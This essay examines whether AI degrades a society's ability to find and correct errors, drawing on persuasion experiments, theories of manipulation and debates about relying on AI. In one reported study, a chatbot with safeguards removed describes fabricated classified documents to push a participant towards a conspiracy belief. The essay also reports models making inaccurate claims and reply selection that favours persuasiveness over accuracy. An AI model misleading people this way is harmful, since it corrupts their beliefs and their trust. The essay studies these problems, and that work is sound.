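Correctability is how fully and how quickly a society finds and reverses its errors. First somebody has to discover that a widespread belief is false, which depends mostly on institutions such as newspapers, courts and universities. Then the people who hold the belief have to give it up, which depends mostly on them as individuals.

The updating model shows how the two combine. Suppose people are 90% sure of a false claim, or odds of 9 to 1, and each report that contradicts it has a likelihood ratio of 3 against the claim. If w is 1, each report divides the odds by 3, so two reports bring people down to 50%. If w is 0.5, it takes four reports. At one report a month, that means four months instead of two. But a public with a w of 1 would also take four months if half the reporters lost their jobs and a report appeared only every two months. Slow correction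 is therefore a sign that something has gone wrong, but the cause could be either the weight people give to reports or the supply of reports.

The debate over Iraq's weapons is an example of a society discovering an error and only partly correcting it. After the 2003 invasion, the US government announced that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* notes that Democrats and Republicans still disagreed sharply about whether it had, and that the gap between them may have grown in the following years. Some respondents may have been expressing party loyalty rather than belief. Even so, the disagreement arose long before chatbots, so slow correction today isn't enough to show that AI has made anything worse.

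Researchers can measure how quickly people correct an error only if somebody has found it. If a society stopped looking for its mistakes, its record of known errors would get shorter and it might appear to be improving. Fast correction can also be a bad sign, because people who believe whatever they heard last will drop a true claim as quickly as a false one when someone contradicts it. A fair test would therefore include some false corrections, to see whether people resist them.

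### When good reasoning starts from poisoned evidence

In a hypothetical country, the national statistics office has an excellent record, but one year it secretly starts to falsify its unemployment figures. The published rate falls from 9% to 5% while the true rate stays at 9%. Most people believe the figures, and they have good reason to.

In an experiment, these people would respond to honest evidence as well as they ever did. The informed-opinion counterfactual, however, would be wrong. The best-informed citizens have read the most official figures, so an estimate that brought everyone up to their level would be further from the truth than current opinion. Correctability would be poor because the office that should catch the error is producing it.

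In his dissertation, Bullock distinguishes between people whose beliefs converge on the message they keep receiving and people whose beliefs converge on the truth. Two citizens who start with different guesses about the unemployment rate could read the figures every month, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and come to agree on 5%. If the true rate is different, their conclusion is false even though they reasoned well.

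In this case, the society's epistemic capacity has fallen even though that of individuals is intact. Lessons in critical thinking therefore wouldn't help much, but an independent audit of the office would. Similarly, if AI-written search summaries repeated one error to millions of readers, those readers might still be judging information as well as ever.

Individuals can't be excused indefinitely, though, because they also ought to update their beliefs about how reliable a source is. If they spend ten years watching their neighbours lose their jobs while official unemployment keeps falling, and still trust the statistics office as much as before, their own judgement is part of the problem.

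### When people distrust everything equally

A public that gave no weight to any report (w = 0) would never fall for a hoax, so it would get a perfect score on any test made up entirely of false claims. But it would also ignore sound evidence. It would have a strong response bias (a general readiness to disbelieve) and no discernment (the ability to accept true claims more readily than false ones). It would never correct its existing errors, and its opinions would fall further behind informed opinion as the world changed.

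Distrust can also be a reasonable response to a bad situation. Suppose half the reports people see on yes-or-no questions come from careful journalists, who are right 90% of the time, and half come from fabricators, who are right 50% of the time, by luck. A reader who can tell them apart should go from 50% to 90% confidence in a claim after a careful report that it is true, and ignore a fabricated one. If the reader can't tell them apart and knows only that reports are right 70% of the time on average, their confidence should go to 70% after either kind.

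The second reader gives too little weight to good journalism and too much to fabrication without making any mistake in reasoning. Her epistemic capacity is still lower than the first reader's. It could have fallen because she stopped paying attention or because the fabricators got better at imitating journalists. Researchers could tell which by testing her on older, cruder fabrications. If she spots those as well as she used to, the decline is due more to better fabrications than to a change in her. In either case, complete distrust would be a mistake, since reports that are right 70% of the time are still useful.

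### When values change, or opinion moves in an unwelcome direction

Gerber and Green separate beliefs, which are people's estimates of whether factual statements are true, from preferences, which are what they like and dislike. Suppose all voters accept two studies, one showing that capital punishment strongly deters murder and another showing that innocent people are sometimes executed. Those who most want a lower murder rate may become more supportive of capital punishment, while those horrified by wrongful executions may become less supportive. A whole country's opinion can shift in the same way if its values change, as may have happened with same-sex marriage.

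Researchers can deal with this by asking about facts separately from policies, but many standard poll questions don't allow it. When people say which party is best able to manage the economy, their answers reflect both what they think the parties would do and whether they care more about unemployment or interest rates. An informed-opinion counterfactual has the same problem if it uses well-informed people from the 1970s as the standard for today, because every later change in values would count as an error.

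Some apparent changes in values come from changes in factual beliefs. A person may say he no longer cares about famine overseas when he has come to believe, wrongly, that food aid never arrives. Showing him good evidence that it does arrive would help reveal whether his values or his factual beliefs had changed.

Analysts find it hardest to be fair about changes of opinion that they dislike. Suppose support for nuclear power falls from 60% to 40% after an accident. An analyst who favours nuclear power may see panic, while an opponent may see people learning from experience. Neither has yet tested the public's judgement. To do so, they could check whether support fell further after a serious leak than after a false alarm, and whether it recovered when investigators found that early reports had exaggerated the damage. If the accident was as bad as people thought, support might stay at 40% even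 if their judgement was excellent.

### Is "degradation" just a label for opinions the analyst rejects?

People rarely say the public has lost its judgement when it agrees with them, so a critic could reasonably suspect that "epistemic degradation" is a respectable way of saying that voters got it wrong. The suspicion has a long history. Althaus (2003), in *The Impact of Information Effects*, recalls Marx's suggestion that a "false consciousness" distracted workers from their material interests. He writes that students of politics have tried ever since, without success, to tell when people's opinions conflict with their interests.

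Appealing to informed opinion doesn't remove the difficulty. Althaus quotes the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, who defines people's interests as the preferences they would have with perfect information, including what they would learn if they could live out the consequences of each choice before making it. Nobody can observe those preferences, so an analyst who claims to know them may be substituting her own political views.

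The best reply is that researchers should specify the test before they know which opinions it will count against. Before collecting data, they would choose the claims, have people from different parties rate the strength of the evidence, and state how large a fall would count as a decline and what result would count as no decline. Hill's experiment has some of these features. Of his six political statements, three would favour the Democrats if true and three would favour the Republicans, and each participant saw one of each kind. The computer determined the strength of the evidence, and his estimate of w would have been the same whichever party he wanted to win.

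This protects against analysts who want a particular verdict, but it doesn't guarantee a good test. Raters from different parties can share a blind spot, and the choice of topics can favour one side even if every question is fair. The requirement to agree on the evidence also pushes researchers towards questions with a settled answer, such as what happened to household income, while much political argument is about questions without one. A panel could rate the evidence on how many people died in a war, but whether the war was worth it depends partly on values, so a test of judgement would have to leave that question out.

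## When AI changes someone's mind, is that persuasion by reasons?

A process test judges a change of belief by how someone brought it about. It doesn't need a panel to rate the evidence, and it applies whether or not the new belief is true. Suppose one doctor persuades a patient to take a blood-pressure drug by going through the results of a large trial, and another persuades her patient by mentioning, at every visit, a neighbour who died of a stroke. Both patients now believe they should take the drug, but only the first has learned why it is likely to help.

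People who call a chatbot manipulative usually apply this kind of test. Whether they are right depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### What counts as manipulation?

On one account, an influence is manipulative when it wrongs people by bypassing their reason. Offering reasons works through people's ability to weigh considerations for and against a claim, while some other influences, such as repeating a slogan until it sounds familiar, change beliefs without it. The account holds that bypassing this ability wrongs people because they deserve the chance to weigh what they come to believe.

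A careful fraud is a counterexample to the view that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Suppose a man selling shares in a mine that doesn't exist shows an investor forged drilling results and invites her to check his arithmetic. She reasons well from the false evidence and loses her savings. A defender of the view could class this as deception rather than manipulation, but the view would then leave out much of what people fear from AI.

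In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. People who know how someone is trying to influence them can allow for it. Hidden influence prevents this and typically exploits a weakness the person isn't aware of, so the decision is no longer fully theirs. The definition would cover a writing assistant whose suggestions slant an essay without the writer noticing.

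People can see what a manipulator is doing and still give in. A mother tells her son that she will spend Christmas alone, as usual, and that he mustn't worry about her. He recognises the tactic from last year but still books a train to visit her. Similarly, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) say in *Position*, a paper on using AI in public deliberation, that a software system could be fully open about how it works and still be manipulative.

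A third account, a version of which the philosopher Michael Klenk has defended, identifies manipulation by the influencer's indifference to whether the audience ends up with a justified belief. A manipulator chooses methods because they work, while someone who persuades by reasons chooses them because they help the audience see what supports the claim. On this account, the fraudster and the mother are both manipulators.

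The account also condemns some people who do no harm. For example, a copywriter on a vaccination campaign might care only about her bonus and quote trial results because market research shows they raise uptake. She would have used a cartoon if that had tested better, but her readers still get accurate evidence and form justified beliefs.

The idea of indifference is hard to apply to chatbots, because it is unclear whether they care about anything. We can instead apply it to the people who write a chatbot's instructions, or to the procedure that selects its replies.

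### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known experiments on AI persuasion appear at first to show persuasion by reasons. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked Americans online to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then had a three-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory. Others chatted with it about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

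Belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the second, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a repeat of the experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. The researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and two months, and found no significant rebound. Even so, most people still believed their theory after the conversation, as psychologist Robbie Sutton pointed out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*. He thinks the psychological longings behind such beliefs remain.

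In 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the article behind these figures, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. They report that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Since September 2026 the study's public data archive, Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Data from*, has listed 2,044 conspiracy believers in the main analyses instead of the original 2,190, and it still puts the fall in belief at about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.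 The central finding is therefore probably sound, although some details may change.

*Just the facts*, a later experiment with 1,297 people, varied the conversations in eight ways to test why they worked. The effect survived when the researchers told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds, and when the chatbot offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when they told the chatbot to persuade people without using any counterevidence. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the effect also holds when people think they are talking to a human, so it doesn't seem to depend on deference to machines.

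Presenting facts may not be the only way a chatbot can weaken belief in conspiracy theories. In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, a chatbot that prompted people to reflect on the uncertainties in their conspiracy theories also weakened their conviction. This approach still engages people's reason, because it prompts them to examine what they believe.

The conversations therefore don't seem to have bypassed reason, and they worked even when nobody hid the aim. They look worse on the indifference account, because the researchers told the chatbot to "very effectively persuade" people out of whatever conspiracy theory they named, whether or not it was true. In about 1% of cases the theory was true. Some participants named MK Ultra, for example, a real CIA programme of mind-control experiments. Belief in the true conspiracies did not measurably fall, although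 there were too few cases for a precise estimate. A professional fact-checker also rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true. Like the copywriter's readers, participants got accurate evidence from a source that had been told to persuade them.

### The same method works for false claims

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 participants to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued either against the theory or for it. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

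| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing against | Arguing for |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.7 |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 |

Neither version was significantly better at one task than the other. With the safeguards removed, people rated the arguments for conspiracies as slightly stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5). They also considered the chatbot about equally unbiased whichever side it took.

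In one example, a participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The chatbot described supposedly classified documents and laboratory findings of barium in the air, and the participant ended the conversation 99% sure. Anyone who believed those documents existed would have had a reason to change their mind. Like the investor in the mine, the participant was reasoning from false evidence.

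A process test applied only to the listener therefore can't separate the good conversations from the bad ones, because in both, people heard what seemed to be evidence and changed their views to fit it. The conversations differed in how the persuader chose what to say. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to use only accurate information, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell sharply, which gave truth an advantage it didn't have without that instruction.

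### Why are chatbots so persuasive?

Political opinions are a harder case, because facts often support both sides. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They measured how far people's opinions moved on a 100-point scale compared with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

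Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Giving the models personal information about participants had a much smaller effect, adding less than half a point on average, although many people worry that AI will persuade by tailoring messages to each person's weaknesses.

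But the researchers checked 466,769 of the claims and rated only 81% as accurate overall. Telling a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The inaccuracy was probably a by-product of producing so many claims, because telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

The study also contains a clear case of indifference to accuracy. *Artificial Influence* (2023) had pointed out that an AI system can draft many replies and use the most persuasive one, much as a politician might choose between speeches from a team of writers. Hackenburg and his colleagues did this with open-source models. At each turn they generated at least 12 replies and sent the one that another model predicted would change the person's opinion most. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.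 A company that trained a chatbot this way could mislead people without anyone intending to.

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and could win cash prizes. Most of the debaters later tried again after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

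| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. Slowing it down also cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The AI also changed behaviour more than professional canvassers did. It raised the average amount people donated to Save the Children out of a £1 bonus by 21p, compared with 7p for the canvassers.

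Whether this is persuasion by reasons depends on why the number of claims matters. Hackenburg and Wagner's team suggest that each claim may add a little weight, or that a longer list is more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. Either would count as responding to reasons, if the claims are true. But people may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims, which would be much closer to bypassing reason. The experimental results are consistent with all three explanations.

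Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. This isn't evidence that discernment has declined, because nobody knows whether people in 1990 would have done better if a fluent stranger had made 37 claims and they had no time to check them.

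### Does being persuaded make people worse at judging?

Changing someone's opinion degrades their judgement only if it leaves them worse at weighing later arguments. A researcher could test for that by randomly assigning some people to a persuasive conversation about, say, rail fares, and then giving everyone strong and weak arguments about an unrelated subject. If the people who had discussed rail fares were worse than the others at telling the strong arguments from the weak ones, the conversation would have damaged their judgement.

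Two experiments come fairly close, and both had encouraging results. After the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, researchers studied 789 Americans, some of whom discussed their conspiracy theories about it with a chatbot. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports that, after a second attempt two months later, those who had talked to the chatbot were half as likely as the others to believe conspiracy theories about the new event. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the chatbot asked questions that encouraged people to examine their own reasoning, and acknowledged when there wasn't enough information to draw a conclusion. People could apply both habits to other subjects.

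The other experiment took place before the 2024 US election. As WashU (2026) reports, Betsy Sinclair and her colleagues gave some of 4,293 registered voters a short AI-written article that warned them about a false rumour, such as one about voting machines. Everyone then read a persuasive article promoting the rumour. Confidence in the rumour rose by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among people who had not seen the warning, and fell slightly among those who had. The benefit was smaller a week later.

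Neither result proves that judgement improved. The voters may only have remembered the answer to one question. People in the assassination study may have become more dismissive of all claims about plots, including true ones, which would be a response bias. Ruling this out would require also testing them on real conspiracies.

The experiment that promoted conspiracy theories offers evidence on both sides. It raised belief in conspiracy theories the chatbot had not mentioned. Trust in AI also rose by half a point on a 7-point scale, more than among people who had heard accurate arguments. Someone who trusts a source more after it has misled them will be easier to mislead next time. On the other hand, when the researchers revealed the deception and had a chatbot correct the false claims, belief fell by 17.7 points, to below where it had started. That suggests people could still respond to good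 evidence, but the same rise and fall would have appeared if they were agreeing with whoever spoke last.

The persuasive effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their political experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The results may differ for people who talk to chatbots every week, and no one has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

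### Could many acceptable persuasions add up to a harm?

Suppose every conversation with a chatbot passes every process test: the chatbot gives reasons, hides nothing, and has instructions to help people reach justified beliefs. A society could still be worse off if most of these conversations were with a few similar systems.

Even honest AI systems make mistakes, and systems with similar training are likely to make similar ones, so their errors don't cancel out. Thousands of canvassers who each move their listeners by 2 points in different directions barely change national opinion, but three chatbots that all move their users by 2 points in the same direction could change the result of a close referendum.

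Shared errors are also harder to notice because people tend to treat related sources as independent. Enríquez and colleagues describe this habit, known as correlation neglect, as one of the obstacles to good public debate. Suppose someone who is 50% sure of a claim asks three chatbots, and each says it is true. If each answer has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the three are independent, the combined ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and she should be about 98% sure. If all three rely on the same web page, the second and third answers add nothing, and she should be only 80% sure. She could find out by asking where the answers came from, but if she doesn't, she will be overconfident in what the page said.

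So a society's epistemic capacity could fall even if no chatbot wronged anyone. People would have more mistakes in common, be more confident in them, and have fewer neighbours who had heard something different.

Control over AI systems adds a political danger. Hackenburg and Wagner's team point out that rich campaigns and governments might get the most persuasive systems first. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the systems could still decide which positions the systems will argue for.

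Newspapers and broadcasters concentrated influence too. For decades, most Americans who watched the evening news chose between three networks with similar bulletins, yet Page and Shapiro found that public opinion in this period mostly responded sensibly to events. Concentration alone therefore doesn't ruin a public's judgement. AI could even spread influence more widely, since a small charity that can't afford canvassers may be able to afford a chatbot. Large-scale persuasion also depends heavily on how many people a message reaches, so a more persuasive AI system won't necessarily have more influence than a television network.

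Concentrated media are not new, but a chatbot's errors may be harder to correct than a broadcaster's. Everyone who watched a news bulletin saw the same thing, so a rival, a regulator or an annoyed viewer could point out a mistake in public. A chatbot's conversations are private and vary from user to user, so a slant could affect millions of people who each have little to compare. A newspaper that misleads its readers also risks its reputation. *Artificial Influence* notes that AI systems don't have reputational concerns in the way humans do, although the companies that sell them do.

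Chatbots are in one respect easier to check than a 1970s news editor was, because researchers can ask a chatbot the same question ten thousand times in an afternoon, with small changes in the wording. Concentration would do the most damage if nobody outside the companies did this testing, or if the outside testers relied on the same few systems to identify wrong answers.

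## Is relying on AI for judgement a loss?

Most people who ask a chatbot a question want an answer rather than a debate, and many are content to let it judge for them. This is a loss only if they would judge better without it. On most subjects people have long relied on other sources, such as doctors, encyclopedias or weather forecasts, and someone with a reliable tool may be right more often than someone who works everything out alone.

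### Most knowledge comes from other people

*Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007) recounts the philosopher John Hardwig's observation that he believed many things for which he had no evidence. He could imagine collecting the evidence for some of them, but the world is too large and life too short to do it for all. Most people who know that smoking causes lung cancer have never read a study of it.

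Hardwig (1985) concluded in *Epistemic Dependence* that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. A patient who reads a library book about moles and overrules her dermatologist has thought more independently than one who accepts the diagnosis, but she is also more likely to be wrong. Hardwig considered relying on experts essential to research too. Philosophers call it a division of epistemic labour when people specialise in finding out different things and take each other's word for the rest.

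Philosophers call what we learn by being told "testimony", and they have long disagreed about what entitles us to believe it. David Hume thought we trust witnesses because experience shows that their reports usually match the facts. On his view, a chatbot with a good record deserves trust like any other source with one. Thomas Reid thought we may trust people by default until we have a reason for doubt. That default is harder to extend to chatbots, because Reid based it partly on people's natural inclination to tell the truth, and a language model has a similar tendency only if its developers managed to train it in. But neither philosopher required listeners to check every claim themselves.

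### From writing to Otto's notebook

People have worried about relying on tools since at least Plato's *Phaedrus*. In it, Socrates tells how the god Theuth invented writing and promised King Thamus of Egypt that it would make his people wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replied that it would make them forgetful, because they would rely on written marks rather than their own memories, and that they would seem to know a great deal while knowing little. People have since worried that calculators would weaken people's arithmetic and that search engines would weaken their memory.

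When Phaedrus complains that Socrates made the story up, Socrates answers that people once listened even to an oak tree, as long as it told the truth, but Phaedrus cares who is speaking. A defender of AI could likewise argue that people should judge a chatbot's answers by their truth rather than their source.

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) went further and argued that a tool can be part of its user's mind. One example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds with a button, including the time to select the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds in the head. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers say that if we would call this process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when part of it happens on a screen.

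Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. He looks up the Museum of Modern Art, reads that it is on 53rd Street, and walks there. His counterpart Inga remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

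If Clark and Chalmers are right, testing people without their tools may be unfair. Otto would do badly without his notebook, just as Inga would do badly without part of her brain. One could object that real mental abilities are the ones we can take anywhere. Clark and Chalmers reply that people could carry a calculator everywhere, and that the brain is also unavailable at times, such as when someone is asleep or drunk.

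Philosophers still dispute whether a tool becomes part of a person's mind when they use it closely. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) traces the dispute back to early critics such as Adams, Aizawa and Rupert. The case for relying on AI doesn't depend on the outcome, since a telescope makes an astronomer better at astronomy whether or not it is part of her mind.

The extended mind argument also fits AI less well than it fits Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers list four features of the notebook: Otto nearly always consults it when it is relevant, can do so easily, automatically accepts what it says, and consciously accepted each entry at some point in the past. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that automatic acceptance is the main mistake people make when working with AI. People who use a language model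 well keep some doubt about its answers, so for them it is "consulted, not extended". The argument therefore applies best to the users who check least, which makes it an awkward defence of relying on AI.

Clark and Chalmers also imagine a Twin Otto, who has mistakenly written down 51st Street as the museum's address. He would presumably discover his mistake when he got there. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a minister has described a treaty fairly may get a wrong answer and never find out.

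### Does AI take over evaluation too?

Writing stores what people know, and a calculator does a sum after somebody has decided which sum to do. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, argue that AI is different because it also explains, weighs alternatives and recommends what to do. They accept that earlier tools often reorganised mental work without causing a decline. They worry that people will hand evaluation over to AI without deciding which parts to keep.

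Search engines left much of that work to readers, who had to compare the listed documents themselves. A chatbot usually gives one finished answer, which may hide disagreements between its sources. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that users then judge the answer by how it sounds. People tend to take fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy. In one mock trial, jurors found the more confident witnesses more credible. This shortcut is often reasonable with people, who tend to speak more fluently about what they know, but a chatbot can be just as fluent when it is wrong.

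The result is Epistemia, in which plausibility replaces evaluation, and which they consider harmful even when every answer is accurate. That seems too strong, because a patient who accepts her dermatologist's diagnosis also skips the evaluation, and Hardwig would say she is right to do so.

The word comes from *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), a study of how AI evaluates sources. A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to do this. The study gave three language models from 2024 the homepages of 2,302 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. It then compared their answers with ratings from NewsGuard, whose staff assess news outlets. The models called 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard rated unreliable "unreliable" too, but GPT-4o mini also gave that label to 33% of the sites that NewsGuard rated reliable. All three models were more likely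 to mislabel reliable sites this way if the sites were right-leaning.

The models seemed to rely partly on verbal signs such as a neutral tone. The published version, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, connects "epistemia" with this confusion of style and reliability. But some of the disagreement may come from the test's design, because NewsGuard also considers things a homepage may not show, such as how an outlet corrects its mistakes. Newer models that can look up an outlet's record may do better.

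Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but think it rests on an unfair comparison between a person who has colleagues, instruments and institutions and a language model on its own. People on their own also misread evidence and express too much confidence, and they are often reliable only because written records, repeated experiments and reviewers catch their mistakes. A tool can also be useful without understanding its subject, as a telescope is in astronomy. Cabitza and Colombo would therefore ask which task people have handed to the AI and who is still responsible for checking the result.

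That is a better question than whether the user did the evaluation, but it makes checking crucial. People who can't check a tool can't tell when it fails, and if nobody else checks it either, they may keep trusting it indefinitely. A good tool may even discourage checking. Hila argues that reliable answers reduce people's incentive to understand a subject, and people who don't understand it will find mistakes harder to spot.

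### Three separate quantities

Much of the disagreement about relying on AI comes from people having different measurements in mind:

- **Accuracy with the tool** is the share of answers people get from it that are right, before they check them.
- **Accuracy without the tool** is the share of questions people get right when they don't have it.
- **Error detection** is the share of the tool's wrong answers that people notice before acting on them.

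People who praise calculators usually mean that people are more accurate when they use them. King Thamus was worried about how accurate people would be without their tools. A society can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on the other.

Suppose people each ask an AI system 100 questions about medicines, benefit rules and politicians' claims. An old system gets 70 right, and people notice half of its errors. A new system gets 90 right, but people notice only a tenth of its errors.

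| Out of 100 answers | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 90 |
| Wrong, and the user notices | 15 | 1 |
| Wrong, and the user believes it | 15 | 9 |

If a is accuracy with the tool and d is the share of errors people catch, the share of answers that mislead them is (1 − a) × (1 − d). That share falls from 15% to 9% with the new system, so people are better off even though they catch far fewer of its mistakes. That would change only if the mistakes they now believe did, on average, at least 1.67 times as much damage each.

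The society is more fragile, though. Suppose the new system's accuracy later drops to 70%, perhaps because its developer changes it or someone plants false documents in the sources it searches. If people still notice only a tenth of its mistakes, 27% of its answers will mislead them, compared with 15% for an equally accurate old system. The new system leaves people better off only while its accuracy stays above about 83%. They might not notice the drop, because they would see only 3 mistakes in every 100 answers instead of 1.

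A complete breakdown of the system would be easier to notice, but it would also make people's accuracy without the system matter more. If that accuracy had fallen from 60% to 50% while they relied on the system, they would get 10 more questions wrong out of every 100 during the breakdown than they would have before relying on it.

People can catch a smaller share of a system's mistakes without having become worse at spotting them. Suppose they always notice obvious mistakes, such as a date in the wrong century, and never notice subtle ones. If half of the old system's mistakes were obvious but only one in ten of the new system's are, detection falls from 50% to 10% even though the people haven't changed. If the new system then started making the old system's kinds of mistakes, with 30% of its answers still wrong, people would catch half of the mistakes again, and the share of answers that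 mislead them would fall from 27% to 15%. As with fabricated news reports, testing people on older mistakes would show whether they had changed.

### When everyone uses the same system

Averages also don't show whether people make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a different version of the old system the same question, and the versions make mistakes independently. About 150 people will believe a wrong answer, and a majority almost never will.

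Now suppose all 1,000 people use the new system and it gives everyone the same answer to each question. It misleads nobody on 90 questions out of 100, but on each of the other 10, about 900 people believe the same wrong answer.

For private decisions, such as which tax form to send, the shared system is still better, because it misleads an average of 90 people per question instead of 150. For majority votes it could be much worse, since most voters would be wrong on one question in ten instead of almost none. Real societies have never had 1,000 independent sources, so the contrast is exaggerated. But *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* warns that similar AI systems could create "monocultures", in which most people frame problems and weigh evidence the same way.

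The comparison between losing a tool and falling asleep is also weaker when people share the same system. If one person forgets something, it does little harm as long as others are awake and can remind them. If everyone depends on one system, they all lose it at the same time.

The average rate of error detection doesn't show whether anyone could warn others about a particular mistake. If 100 out of 1,000 people notice each mistake, those 100 could warn the rest, provided they had a way to be heard and were believed. The average would be the same if everyone noticed the same one mistake in ten and missed the other nine, but then nobody could warn anyone about those nine.

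### When is it reasonable to rely on AI?

People need to know how reliable a system is on the kind of question they are asking. Hila says that people who can't give their own reasons for a claim should at least keep assessing the reliability of its source. An overall score for the system may not be enough, because some of its verdicts can be stronger evidence than others. If NewsGuard's ratings were correct, a verdict of "reliable" from GPT-4o mini had a likelihood ratio of at least 4, while a verdict of "unreliable" had a ratio of about 3, because the model also rated a third of the reliable sites as unreliable. Figures like these go out of date when the system or the news changes. *Architecting Trust* therefore proposes minimum standards of competence in each field before release, and tests of whether systems keep their knowledge accurate as new information appears.

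A second opinion helps only if it comes from a source that doesn't make the same mistakes, perhaps an official record or a knowledgeable friend. AI can also provide the second opinion. *Architecting Trust* suggests that an AI agent could help someone talking to a lawyer or financial adviser by explaining jargon, looking for conflicts of interest and proposing questions. A client who used such an agent would be relying on AI to check an expert more thoroughly than before.

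Most users don't need to be able to check the system as long as somebody can. Suppose independent auditors check 200 randomly chosen answers every month. They would expect to find about 20 mistakes if the system was 90% accurate and about 60 if it was 70% accurate, so they would quickly notice a fall that most users had missed. But the auditors must be able to recognise a wrong answer without asking the same system. Dellsén defends a similar division of responsibility in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, arguing that judging the evidence for oneself is an ideal for experts even if it isn't one for everybody else.

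Auditors would find the job easier if AI systems listed their evidence and stated what would prove them wrong, as *Architecting Trust* recommends. The same paper warns that current models can produce a plausible explanation for an answer they reached another way. Auditors would therefore have to check the evidence as well as the explanation.

Finally, people need a way to manage if an AI system fails. For individuals, *Doom Researching* (2026) describes Clark's idea of "extended cognitive hygiene", habits that keep a tool from weakening its user's thinking. For societies, *Architecting Trust* proposes "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. Such precautions cost money. A hospital that trains radiologists to read scans without AI is paying for a skill it may rarely use, and it will be tempted to stop if the AI works well for ten years. How much the hospital should spend depends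 partly on how long the skill would take to rebuild. Training a new group of radiologists takes years and requires someone who still knows how to teach them.

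## How could AI lower a society's knowledge and judgement over decades?

A hospital can decide to train radiologists to work without AI because it knows which skill it might lose. But people produce much of a society's knowledge while solving their own problems, so nobody is responsible for preserving it. For example, a programmer who spends an evening fixing a strange bug in her own software may post the solution online, where it helps everyone who later runs into the same bug. If a chatbot gives her the fix in ten seconds, she has nothing to post.

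Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this worry mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a purely theoretical working paper that has not gone through peer review. They divide the knowledge people need into two kinds. General knowledge is useful to everyone, such as how infections spread or what a bond is. Context-specific knowledge is about one person's situation, such as a patient's symptoms or an investor's debts. A good decision usually needs both.

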